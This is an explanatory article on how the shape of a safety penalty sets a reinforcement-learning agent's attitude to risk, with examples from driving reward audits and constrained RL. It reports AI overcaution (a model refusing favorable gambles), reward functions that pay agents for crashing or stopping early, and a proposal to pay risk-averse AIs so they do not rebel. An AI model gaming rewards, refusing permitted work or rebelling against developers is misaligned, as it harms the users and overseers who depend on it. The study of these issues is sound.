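# How the Shape of a Safety Penalty Sets an Agent's Attitude to Risk

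## How a penalty's shape becomes an attitude to risk

A safety penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward to steer it away from harmful outcomes. Engineers use such penalties when they program robots, train self-driving cars and fine-tune language models. A training procedure then adjusts the agent to make its average reward, after penalties, as high as it can. The designer chooses both the size of the penalty and its shape. The penalty may grow in proportion to the harm, grow faster and faster as the harm increases, or stop growing past some point. An agent that maximizes an average will choose among risky options differently under a curved penalty than under a straight one, even if the two penalties agree on every outcome the designer checked.

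Most research on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Each run of a policy produces a reward and a cost, c, which measures how unsafe the run was. The designer sets a limit, d, and a run violates the limit when c exceeds d. The slack, d − c, is the distance left before the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, states the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. This limit on expected cost is called an expected-cost constraint. It bounds the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed the limit as long as enough others fall below it.

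A penalty replaces a hard limit with a deduction from the objective. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) describes the classical method. To maximize a quantity f while keeping another quantity at or below zero, the designer maximizes f minus a coefficient times a penalty function of the other quantity. The penalty function is usually zero when the limit is met and the square of the excess when it is not. As the coefficient rises, the solution approaches that of the original constrained problem. The designer chooses both the coefficient, which sets the penalty's weight, and the function, which sets its shape, but most tuning effort goes to the weight.

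### The penalty as a utility function

A run with cost c receives a penalty φ(c), and C denotes the cost while it is still uncertain. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus E[φ(C)], where E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. Economists describe choice under uncertainty in the same way, with a person assigning a utility to each outcome and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The negative of the penalty, −φ, is therefore a utility function over cost, even if the designer did not intend it to be one.

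Two gambles illustrate this when the cost limit is 1. The steady gamble always has a cost of 0.9. The spread gamble has a cost of 0.4 or 1.4 with equal chance, so it also averages 0.9, but it exceeds the limit half the time. The table gives each gamble's average penalty under four penalty shapes.

| Penalty on cost c | Steady gamble | Spread gamble | Sure cost as bad as the spread gamble | The agent picks |
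|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (straight line) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | either |
| c² (curves upward) | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.03 | steady |
| √c (flattens) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | spread |
| c, capped at 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | spread |

The results in the table follow from Jensen's inequality. For any function φ that curves upward, E[φ(C)] ≥ φ(E[C]), so the average penalty is at least the penalty on the average cost. With a squared penalty, for example, raising the cost from 0.9 to 1.4 adds 1.15 to the penalty, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 saves only 0.65, so an even chance of the two changes raises the average penalty. The two changes cancel exactly if the penalty is a straight line. If the penalty curve flattens as cost rises, the inequality reverses and the agent gains from spread in the cost.

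The fourth column of the table lists certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that an agent rates as equal to a given gamble. Under the squared penalty, the spread gamble's certainty equivalent is √1.06, or about 1.03. An agent with that penalty would therefore prefer a sure cost of 1.02, which violates the limit every time, to the gamble, which violates it half the time. Because c² does not depend on the limit, it can make an agent averse to spread without making it stay within the limit.

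Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, tested the link between shape and behavior on an investment problem. They had a learning algorithm divide capital among 30 assets, where assets with higher average returns also had more variable returns. They passed each return through an exponential utility function before averaging. A single number set the function's curvature, which they varied while keeping the assets the same. At high curvature, the algorithm chose portfolios with a narrow range of returns and a lower average. At low curvature, it aimed almost entirely for the highest average return and ignored the variance.

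Caps on losses often arise without anyone designing them. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stop collecting rewards and incurring losses once a budget runs out. In its example, an AI assistant has one round left with a user whose remaining patience is worth 10 points. It can ask for more detail, which yields 1 point for certain. It can give a moderate answer, which yields 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which yields 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The expected rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But the user leaves when patience reaches zero, so the assistant can never lose more than 10 points. With losses capped at 10, the expected rewards become 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant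 picks the extremely detailed answer.

Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, since the assistant would still count it as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer in this position cannot discourage the disaster by penalizing it more heavily. In the example, a bonus on the neutral outcome does work, because asking for more detail can never lead to the disaster. The effect also depends on how much future reward the agent could lose. With many rounds remaining and little budget, the same agent turns cautious, because running out of budget forfeits all later rewards. These results assume an ideally rational agent that knows every probability, and a trained system may take more or less risk than that agent would.

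### Curvature divided by slope

A number for the strength of the attitude comes from a short calculation. Suppose the cost has average m and a small variance σ², and let π be the extra sure cost that the agent would accept to be rid of the spread. Economists call π the risk premium. By definition φ(m + π) = E[φ(C)]. For small quantities the left side is close to φ(m) + φ′(m)π and the right side is close to φ(m) + ½φ″(m)σ², where φ′ is the slope of the penalty and φ″ its curvature. Setting the two equal gives

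π ≈ ½ σ² · φ″(m) / φ′(m).

The ratio φ″/φ′ is the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion. Textbooks usually write it as −u″/u′, for a utility u over wealth. The two forms agree when slack replaces wealth, because an agent is better off with more slack, as an investor is with more money. For the squared penalty at a cost of 0.9, the measure is 1/0.9, or 1.11. The spread gamble has variance 0.25, so the formula gives a premium of 0.139. This is close to the exact figure of 0.130, even though the gamble is not small.

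The slope φ′ is the marginal penalty, the extra penalty for a little more cost. The Arrow-Pratt measure is the proportional rate at which the marginal penalty increases. A linear penalty has a constant marginal penalty, so its measure is zero at every cost, including costs above the limit. For c² the measure is 1/c, which falls from 2 at a cost of 0.5 to 1 at a cost of 1. The agent therefore becomes less averse to a given spread in cost as it nears the limit, which few designers who choose a squared penalty intend.

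An exponential penalty keeps the Arrow-Pratt measure constant. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, show by expansion that such a criterion is, to a first approximation, the average plus half the exponent's coefficient times the variance, so the coefficient sets the weight on variance. A safety engineer would more often want an aversion that grows as slack shrinks. In the economics of wealth, this is decreasing risk aversion, one of the concepts that Pratt (2013) ties to the risk premium in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper. A penalty whose slope grows without bound at the limit, as a barrier's does, must have an Arrow-Pratt measure that also grows without bound there. A hinge penalty bends only at the limit, where φ″ does not exist and the measure is therefore undefined.

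Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, sets out the theorem that supports the Arrow-Pratt measure. One agent has the higher measure at every point exactly when it assigns every gamble a certainty equivalent at least as unfavorable as the other agent's. This theorem compares gambles with sure outcomes. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argues that the Arrow-Pratt measures are generally too weak for comparing one risky situation with another. Robots and language models seldom have a sure outcome available, so the measure is better for describing a penalty than for predicting what an agent will do amid noise it cannot remove.

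The ratio φ″/φ′ depends on the penalty's shape but not on its weight. Let φ(c) = w·g(c), where w is the weight and g is the shape. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies both φ″ and φ′ by ten, so the ratio doesn't change. Among gambles that earn the same reward, the agent's choices therefore depend only on g. The weight determines how much reward the agent will give up to reduce cost. For example, the agent would give up about ½σ²φ″ to remove a small spread in cost with variance σ², and that amount scales with w. If an agent takes wild gambles under a straight or capped penalty and the designer responds by raising w, the change penalizes all cost more heavily but doesn't affect how the agent chooses among gambles that earn the same reward.

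A penalty's weight and its shape can each make an agent too cautious or not cautious enough. On the weight, Belouadah and colleagues observe that penalty methods give either overly conservative policies or persistent violations unless they are carefully tuned. On the shape, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) examines a proposal to train AI systems to be averse to risk in money, so that a modest payment would outweigh the appeal of rebelling against their developers. With a constant Arrow-Pratt measure of 0.01 per dollar, a system would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of an arbitrarily large fortune. With a measure 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million to have the same effect. With a measure that is too large, the system would be so averse to spread that it would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than accept the 51% chance of $394.

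### Before averaging or after

So far, we have assumed that the penalty is applied to the cost of each outcome and the results are then averaged, as in E[φ(C)]. Many published methods instead average the cost first and then apply the penalty to that average, as in φ(E[C]). The two formulas look nearly identical, and both are called penalties.

The two gambles show the difference between penalizing the average cost and penalizing each outcome. Both have an average cost of 0.9, so a penalty on the average is the same for both, however steeply it curves, and creates no aversion to spread. Suppose the penalty is the squared excess over the limit of 1. Applied to the average, it is zero for both gambles. Applied to each outcome, it is still zero for the steady gamble but averages 0.08 for the spread gamble, which exceeds the limit by 0.4 half the time (0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08).

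The method of Belouadah and colleagues averages the cost before applying the penalty. It adds the squared excess of the expected cost over the limit to a more conventional penalty scheme. Squaring strengthens the correction during training when the policy is far over the limit and eases it near the boundary, but it does not help the algorithm choose between a steady policy and an erratic one with the same average cost. Tamar and colleagues also apply a squared excess to a statistic of the whole policy, but their statistic is the variance of the total reward. Their agent avoids spread because the limit is on variance, not because the excess is squared.

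Research on agents with several objectives distinguishes the expected scalarised return, which applies the curved function to each run and then averages, from the scalarised expected return, which averages first. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the choice depends on how people will use the policy. A patient gets one course of treatment and has to live with its result, so the function should be applied before averaging. Someone who runs a policy many times and cares only about the total can average first. If the function is a straight line, both orders give the same value.

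*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the best policy depends on whether the score is applied before or after averaging across runs. The agent has two objectives, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of what it earns on each, a curved function that favors balance. If the score applies to average earnings, the best policy flips a coin between an action that serves one objective and an action that serves the other, which scores log 25. If each run is scored separately, the same coin flip scores only log 9, because every run favors one objective over the other. A middle action that serves both objectives moderately scores log 16 under either method, so it is the best choice when runs are scored separately.

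How much this matters depends on the number of runs. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) attribute the gap to Jensen's inequality and prove that the reward lost to it is at most an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. They warn that a policy that is optimal for the average may do badly in cases such as a robot that trains in a simulator and then acts once in the real world. By the same analysis, an expected-cost constraint means the same thing for one run as for a million, because it is linear. But it does not limit spread, and both gambles satisfy it with 0.1 to spare.

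Averaging first is popular partly for computational reasons. Standard algorithms split the value of a situation into reward already collected and reward still to come. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* points out that a curved function of the total does not split this way. An agent with a per-outcome penalty on its total cost must track the cost it has already accumulated, because the right action in the same place may depend on how much slack is left. Kim and colleagues therefore add the running total to the agent's description of its situation.

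### A running example

One small problem is enough to compare the shapes that designers use. An agent chooses an intended level x, which might be the speed of a delivery robot, and can set it anywhere from zero upward. It earns a reward of x. It incurs a cost of x + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with average zero and standard deviation 0.1. The limit is 1. With a per-outcome penalty φ, the agent maximizes

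x − E[φ(x + ε)].

If the agent raises x by a tiny amount h, it gains h in reward and its expected penalty rises by h·E[φ′(x + ε)]. As long as the expected marginal penalty is below 1, raising x pays. Once it is above 1, lowering x pays. The optimum is therefore the level at which

E[φ′(x + ε)] = 1.

For a penalty that curves upward, this point is a true maximum because the expected marginal penalty only rises with x. No such point exists if the expected marginal penalty stays below 1 at every level, in which case the agent raises x without end, or if it exceeds 1 even at x = 0, in which case the agent does nothing. Writing the penalty as a weight w times a shape g turns the condition into E[g′(x + ε)] = 1/w. The weight therefore determines how steep the shape must be at the optimum, and the shape determines the cost level at which it is that steep.

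Without noise, the agent would choose the level x at which the marginal penalty φ′(x) equals 1. Noise changes that choice only if it changes the average of φ′, and by Jensen's inequality the average rises only if φ′ itself curves upward. For a squared penalty, φ′ is a straight line, so the agent chooses the same x with or without noise, even though the noise makes it worse off and it would give up some reward to remove it. Slowing down would not reduce the noise, which in this example is the same at every level. A penalty that curves upward therefore produces a safety margin against noise only if its marginal penalty also curves upward.

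The example also gives a scale for interpreting the results. The average slack is 1 − x, and the noise determines how often the cost exceeds the limit.

| Intended level x | Average slack, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of violating the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.13% |

### Overcaution, boundary-hugging and tail blindness

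An overcautious agent gives up reward to stay further from the limit than the designer wanted, in the extreme by doing nothing. Measuring overcaution requires knowing how much risk the designer would accept. If the designer would tolerate violations in 2.3% of runs, the best permissible level is 0.8, and an agent that settles at 0.5 gives up 0.3 of reward, or three eighths of what was available. Belouadah and colleagues report a related quantity, the share of reward that an algorithm keeps while bringing a policy back within its limit.

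For language models, the equivalent test is a bet that the model ought to take. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes training models toward a constant Arrow-Pratt measure of 0.01 per dollar, at which a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. A correctly trained model should prefer the flip to a sure $37 but not to a sure $39. The paper also includes separate items on which the favorable gamble is the right answer, to catch models that have learned to avoid all risk. One trained model, based on Google's Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every item that tested the exact degree of risk aversion.

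Boundary-hugging means settling on or just beside the limit, so that small errors cause violations. The natural measure is average slack divided by the standard deviation of the noise, together with the frequency of violations, which Belouadah and colleagues also track. An agent at x = 1 exactly satisfies the expected-cost constraint but breaks the limit in half its runs. Agents near the limit are also more vulnerable to misjudging their own level. An error of 0.1 raises the violation rate from 16% to 50% for an agent aiming at 0.9, but only from 0.13% to 2.3% for one aiming at 0.7.

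Tail blindness is indifference to how bad the rare worst outcomes are. Measuring average slack or counting violations will not detect it. The test is to hold the probability of a disaster fixed, make the disaster worse, and see whether the agent responds. In the running example, suppose that one run in a thousand carries an extra cost K. Under a straight-line penalty with slope 1, the agent would give up K/1000 in reward to remove that possibility, so it would give up ten times as much to prevent a disaster ten times as bad. Under an upward-curving penalty, the amount grows faster than K. Under a capped penalty, it stops growing and never exceeds a thousandth of the cap. The assistant described by Jarne Ornia and colleagues fails this test because no increase in the loss changes its choice.

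An agent can be overcautious in ordinary operation and still ignore rare, extreme outcomes, so a good result on one measure is not evidence about the others. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered current language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the paper treats as risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 refused to gamble very often, which would be overcautious whenever the gamble was a good one. However, every bet had even odds, so the results don't show how the models handle very unlikely, extreme outcomes, which the paper identifies as especially relevant to safety and still in need of study.

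## Fixed crash penalties in self-driving research

The simplest safety penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward if it violates the limit and nothing if it doesn't. Many researchers who train self-driving cars with reinforcement learning penalize collisions this way. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) cite a dozen works that do, and object that the penalty is the same for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

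Newer designs often keep a fixed crash penalty. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a car to cross intersections with a penalty of 50 for any collision and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and gives a stretch −5 if the car collides with anything, however hard the impact, or strays more than half a meter outside the drivable area. Whether such a penalty makes a car careful depends on how much reward the car gets for driving and how much it loses by standing still.

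### The indifference-point test

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a test that needs no training run. It compares three outcomes: the car stays parked, the car completes its trip, or the car drives well until it crashes halfway. The tester adds up the reward for each outcome and looks for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

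G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward. An agent that maximizes this reward would drive if its chance of success were above p and stay parked if it were below.

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores 10 and a crash scores −90. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, or p = 0.9. The agent would therefore accept any crash risk below 10% per trip. If each trip is 1 km long, an agent at this threshold completes an average of nine trips per crash and drives half of the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 9.5 km per crash. To lower the acceptable risk to one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to lower the crash score to about −10 million.

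The indifference point also depends on the score for staying parked. Many driving rewards deduct a little every moment to discourage dawdling. If those deductions bring the parked score down to −50, p falls to 0.4, and the agent would drive even with a 59% chance of crashing. If the parked score falls below the crash score, no indifference point exists, and the agent would drive to a certain crash rather than stay parked.

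### The audit

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues for autonomous driving. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details, since only one paper fully described its reward function and task. Collisions seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test.

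Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This function awards 1 point per meter of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km route it gives 501 points for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. Another reward function deducts 10 points for a crash and 1 point for every second that passes. A car that would otherwise be stuck behind an obstacle for much longer than ten seconds scores higher by driving into it, because the crash ends the episode and stops the deductions.

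The other two reward functions rank the outcomes correctly but allow a great deal of risk. One deducts 10 points for a crash and awards 1 point for clearing an intersection, with a small deduction for time. Its indifference point is a success rate of 83%, or about one crash every 0.11 km on a very short route. The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of 96%, or about one crash per kilometer. Its crash penalty rises with the square of the car's speed.

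For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, a published estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers.

The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to police, while the reward functions count every collision. Some route lengths and speeds in the audit were also assumed, and one of the nine tasks was a racing video game. But these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. All nine reward functions scored a completed trip above a crash, so a car that can drive safely will do so, and the audit therefore doesn't show that cars trained on these rewards crash often. The indifference point matters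 when the car cannot drive safely, for example in thick fog, and has to decide whether to set off.

The same arithmetic gives similar results for some later designs. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* has an indifference point of one third, or two crashes for every success, if we count only its rewards for arriving and colliding and score a parked car at 0. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated traffic with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, after which the car may continue. A car that crashes once and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, more than a car that never moves. That may be acceptable in simulated traffic, but the same reward would be a poor starting point for a real car.

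### The lump sum in the running example

In the running example, with its limit of 1 and noise of 0.1, a lump sum L for exceeding the limit makes the expected penalty L times the chance of a violation. The agent therefore picks the level x that maximizes

x − L · Φ((x − 1)/0.1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The lump sum is thus closely related to a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation directly.

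The expected marginal penalty follows a bell curve centered on the limit, while the agent gains 1 point per unit of x. For L = 1, the marginal penalty peaks at about 4 and equals 1 at two levels, 0.83 and 1.17. The lower level is the cautious optimum, where the agent violates the limit in 4.8% of runs and has an expected net score of about 0.79. Between the two levels, going faster adds more expected penalty than reward. Above 1.17, a violation is already so likely that more speed adds little to the expected penalty, and the net score rises again, returning to 0.79 at about 1.79. A robot that can go faster than that does best at its top speed, where it incurs the penalty on practically every run.

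| Lump sum L | Cautious optimum | Chance of violation there | Level above which the agent stops holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | – | any |
| 1 | 0.83 | 4.8% | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.33% | 10.7 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.03% | 101 |

If the fixed penalty is below about 0.25, the expected marginal penalty never reaches 1, so the agent never holds back. Above 0.25, a tenfold increase in the penalty lowers the cautious optimum by only about 0.1 but multiplies the level at which the agent stops holding back by about ten. A large fixed penalty can therefore work well on a machine with a low top speed and fail on a faster one with the same reward.

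A lump-sum penalty doesn't grow once the agent passes the safety limit, so the agent has no reason to make a violation less severe. Like any capped penalty, it produces tail blindness, and it also makes the agent seek risk once a violation is likely. Suppose a car can either brake hard and hit an obstacle at walking pace for certain, or swerve at full speed with a 10% chance of missing it. If every crash carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 1 for braking and 0.9 for swerving, so the car swerves.

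### Penalties that grow with severity

Designers have tried several ways of penalizing worse crashes more heavily. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, however hard the impact. Other designs base the penalty on damage to the car. Abouelazm and colleagues note that this damage is easy to compute in a simulator but extremely difficult to compute in real traffic, and they consider the speed at impact more practical.

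The effect depends on how steeply the penalty rises with speed. LeTS-Drive deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in meters per second, so the penalty for a crash at 6 m/s is 3.8 times the penalty at 3 m/s. *How to Brake?* (2025), on emergency braking between two other vehicles, uses the square of the relative speed, which makes the ratio 4. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) multiplies a base penalty by 1 + 0.1v, which makes it only 1.2. A steeper penalty gives the car more reason to brake when it can no longer avoid a collision. In the running example, adding a penalty of more than 1 per unit of excess cost to the lump sum would remove the incentive to speed up beyond the limit. A smaller added penalty would only move the point at which that incentive takes over.

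Scaling the penalty by severity does not by itself prevent crashes. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained cars to cross intersections without traffic lights, using a collision penalty that doubles between standstill and top speed. At half of the maximum traffic density, a car whose other rewards covered only traffic rules and progress collided in 42.5% of runs. Adding rewards for driving style and comfort reduced this to 35.5%, and adding a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles reduced it to 19.6%. At full density, the car trained with the closeness penalty still collided in 38.8% of runs. The experiment did not compare the speed-scaled penalty with a flat one, so it can't show how much the scaling helped. It does suggest that a car learns more from a penalty it receives before impact.

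### Large penalties and cars that never move

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if each crash carries a very large penalty, the car may score better by staying put than by driving. The training algorithm then teaches it not to move, and it never gathers the experience it needs to improve.

Experiments on SafeLife, a group of grid-based games for testing whether agents avoid needless damage, show that this worry is realistic. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of penalty weights. The penalty was proportional to the damage, so the experiments tested its weight and not the lump-sum shape. In one game, the agent had to remove patterns of cells without disturbing others. Small weights made little difference to safety or performance. Above a weight of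 about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and damage fell to nearly zero only after performance had collapsed, so no weight in between gave an agent that was both useful and safe.

The results were no better in two other games. When the task was to create patterns, agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause little damage, but not both. Every agent had a worse combined score for reward and damage than one that took no action. In a navigation game, the agents could have avoided most lasting damage by walking through sturdy patterns instead of fragile ones. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but the agents did not reliably learn to take the sturdier route at any penalty weight.

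Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck in this way but argue that the solution is to change the training method. The reward function defines what the designer wants, so it should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward has the right risk tolerance. They propose this as future work and did not test it. Designers commonly adjust the reward to help the car learn. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done so by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily, which favors penalties small enough to learn from.

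Fixed deductions can also reward a car for stopping partway. CARLA's public leaderboard used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a fixed factor for each infraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) shows that if infractions are frequent enough, this score peaks before the end of the route, so a car scores higher by stopping early. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the best agents scored 6.8 out of 100 under that version of the leaderboard, and the next version changed the formula to encourage cars to finish the route.

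### When a finite penalty is large enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large a lump-sum penalty must be before the best policy never fails. They divide a system's possible situations into those from which it can still avoid failure forever and "doomed" ones, from which failure is certain. A robot that has rolled off a shelf but not yet hit the floor is doomed. The best policy is safe if the agent values every doomed situation less than every situation from which it can still avoid failure, and a penalty on failure lowers the value of the doomed ones. If a doomed system always fails within some maximum time, a finite penalty is enough, and any larger one leads to equally good policies.

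The sufficient penalty in their continuous-time result is

p* = (Rτ − V) · e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

Here T is the longest a doomed system can last before failing, and τ is the agent's time horizon, beyond which rewards count for little. R is the highest rate of reward available in a doomed situation, and V is the lowest value of any situation that the agent can still save. The exponential appears because the agent discounts future penalties. In Massiani and colleagues' shelf example, the robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling, because the reward is badly designed. With a horizon of 1, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 39 if it takes 3, and 295 if it takes 5. They therefore advise penalizing the earliest event after which failure is certain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also derives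 a sufficient penalty by assuming that an unsafe action leads to failure within a fixed number of steps.

The size of the penalty needed depends as much on the rest of the reward as on the delay. For a simulated satellite, a penalty of 1 was enough when the agent earned points only for resting at the target, but the penalty had to be 111 when the agent earned points for being near the target at any speed, including speeds it could not recover from.

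These results cover systems without randomness and designers who permit no failures. If the designer permits some risk, a penalty may not produce that level of risk. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a profitable action that leads to failure, and the designer would allow this 10% of the time. The agent does best by always taking the action if the penalty is below 10, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent does equally well at any rate, so the penalty gives it no reason to choose the permitted one. This all-or-nothing response resembles the abrupt change in SafeLife, although difficulties in learning could also explain that change.

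*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) extends the question to random environments, where even the best policy may sometimes fail. If the penalty is above a threshold, the best policy makes failure as unlikely as possible. The threshold grows with the range of possible rewards and the longest expected time to finish, and it shrinks as the agent's choices have more influence on whether it ends safely. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, the longest expected time is 20 steps, and any two policies differ somewhere by at least 0.5 in their chance of ending safely, the threshold is 1.1 × 20 / 0.5 = 44. If that difference is only 0.05, the threshold is 440. In experiments on a small grid with lava, larger penalties also slowed learning. The theorem assumes that the agent must eventually reach either a goal or a failure. A car can stay parked instead, and a penalty large enough to minimize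 its chance of crashing would keep it parked.

The experiment by Sisask and colleagues gives some evidence on how penalty size affects simulated traffic. They gave each car its own randomly chosen base penalties, between 0 and 1, for leaving the road and for hitting other vehicles. Cars with very low off-road penalties left the road more often, but above 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. Reaching a waypoint earned 0.25 points, so above that level the penalty for leaving the road once was larger than the reward for a waypoint. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one car had a collision penalty below 0.1, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference, perhaps because one driver has a limited ability to avoid a collision.

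## Logarithmic barriers in constrained reinforcement learning

A logarithmic barrier penalizes the agent for getting close to the limit, well before any violation. For a cost c and a limit d, the penalty is

φ(c) = −μ log(d − c),

where log is the natural logarithm and μ is the barrier's weight. The penalty grows without bound as the slack, d − c, shrinks to zero. Beyond the limit the logarithm is undefined, and by convention the penalty there is infinite.

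The marginal penalty is μ/(d − c), so halving the slack d − c doubles it. With μ = 0.1, the marginal penalty is 0.2 at a slack of 0.5, 1 at a slack of 0.1, and 10 at a slack of 0.01. The curvature is μ/(d − c)², and dividing it by the slope gives an Arrow-Pratt measure of 1/(d − c). The agent's aversion to spread therefore rises from 2 at a slack of 0.5 to 100 at a slack of 0.01, regardless of μ. Under a squared penalty, by contrast, the measure falls as cost rises. The barrier gives the agent the same attitude to risk as an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, with slack in place of wealth.

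### The barrier in the running example

In the running example, the agent earns a reward of x for an intended level x, and the limit is 1. Without noise, it raises x until the marginal penalty μ/(1 − x) equals the marginal reward of 1. It therefore stops at x = 1 − μ and gives up μ in reward compared with stopping at the limit. With μ = 0.1, it stops at 0.9.

Now suppose that the cost includes noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Averaging the marginal penalty over the noise gives the condition

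(μ/0.2) · log[(1.1 − x)/(0.9 − x)] = 1.

For μ = 0.1, the solution is x ≈ 0.87. With a squared penalty, the agent chooses the same level with or without noise, but the barrier's marginal penalty curves upward, so noise makes the agent stay further from the limit.

| Weight μ | Level without noise | Level with noise | Slack left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
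| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.896 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | under a billionth |

The agent always stays far enough below the limit that the worst noise can't push it over, however small the weight μ is. As μ shrinks, the level approaches 0.9, the highest at which no run can violate the limit. A designer who would accept a few violations in exchange for more reward can't make that trade by lowering the weight.

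The method fails if the noise is normally distributed, as it was in the earlier calculations. Normal noise has no largest value, so every level carries some chance of crossing the limit and incurring an infinite penalty. The expected penalty is therefore infinite at every level, even at x = 0, where a violation requires noise ten standard deviations above average and has a probability below one in 10²³. This leaves the agent with no basis for choosing among levels.

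### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Most barrier methods in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by averaging the cost before applying the barrier. An early example is Interior-point Policy Optimization, or IPO, which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, adapted from a classical technique for constrained optimization. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. Each round of training has four steps:

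1. The agent runs its current policy many times, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm estimates the policy's average cost and how much better or worse than average each action turned out.
3. It adds log(d − average cost)/t to PPO's usual objective, where t is a number that the designer chooses. The barrier's weight μ is therefore 1/t.
4. It adjusts the policy a little in the direction that most improves this sum, and the next round begins.

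If the task has several limits, each gets its own barrier.

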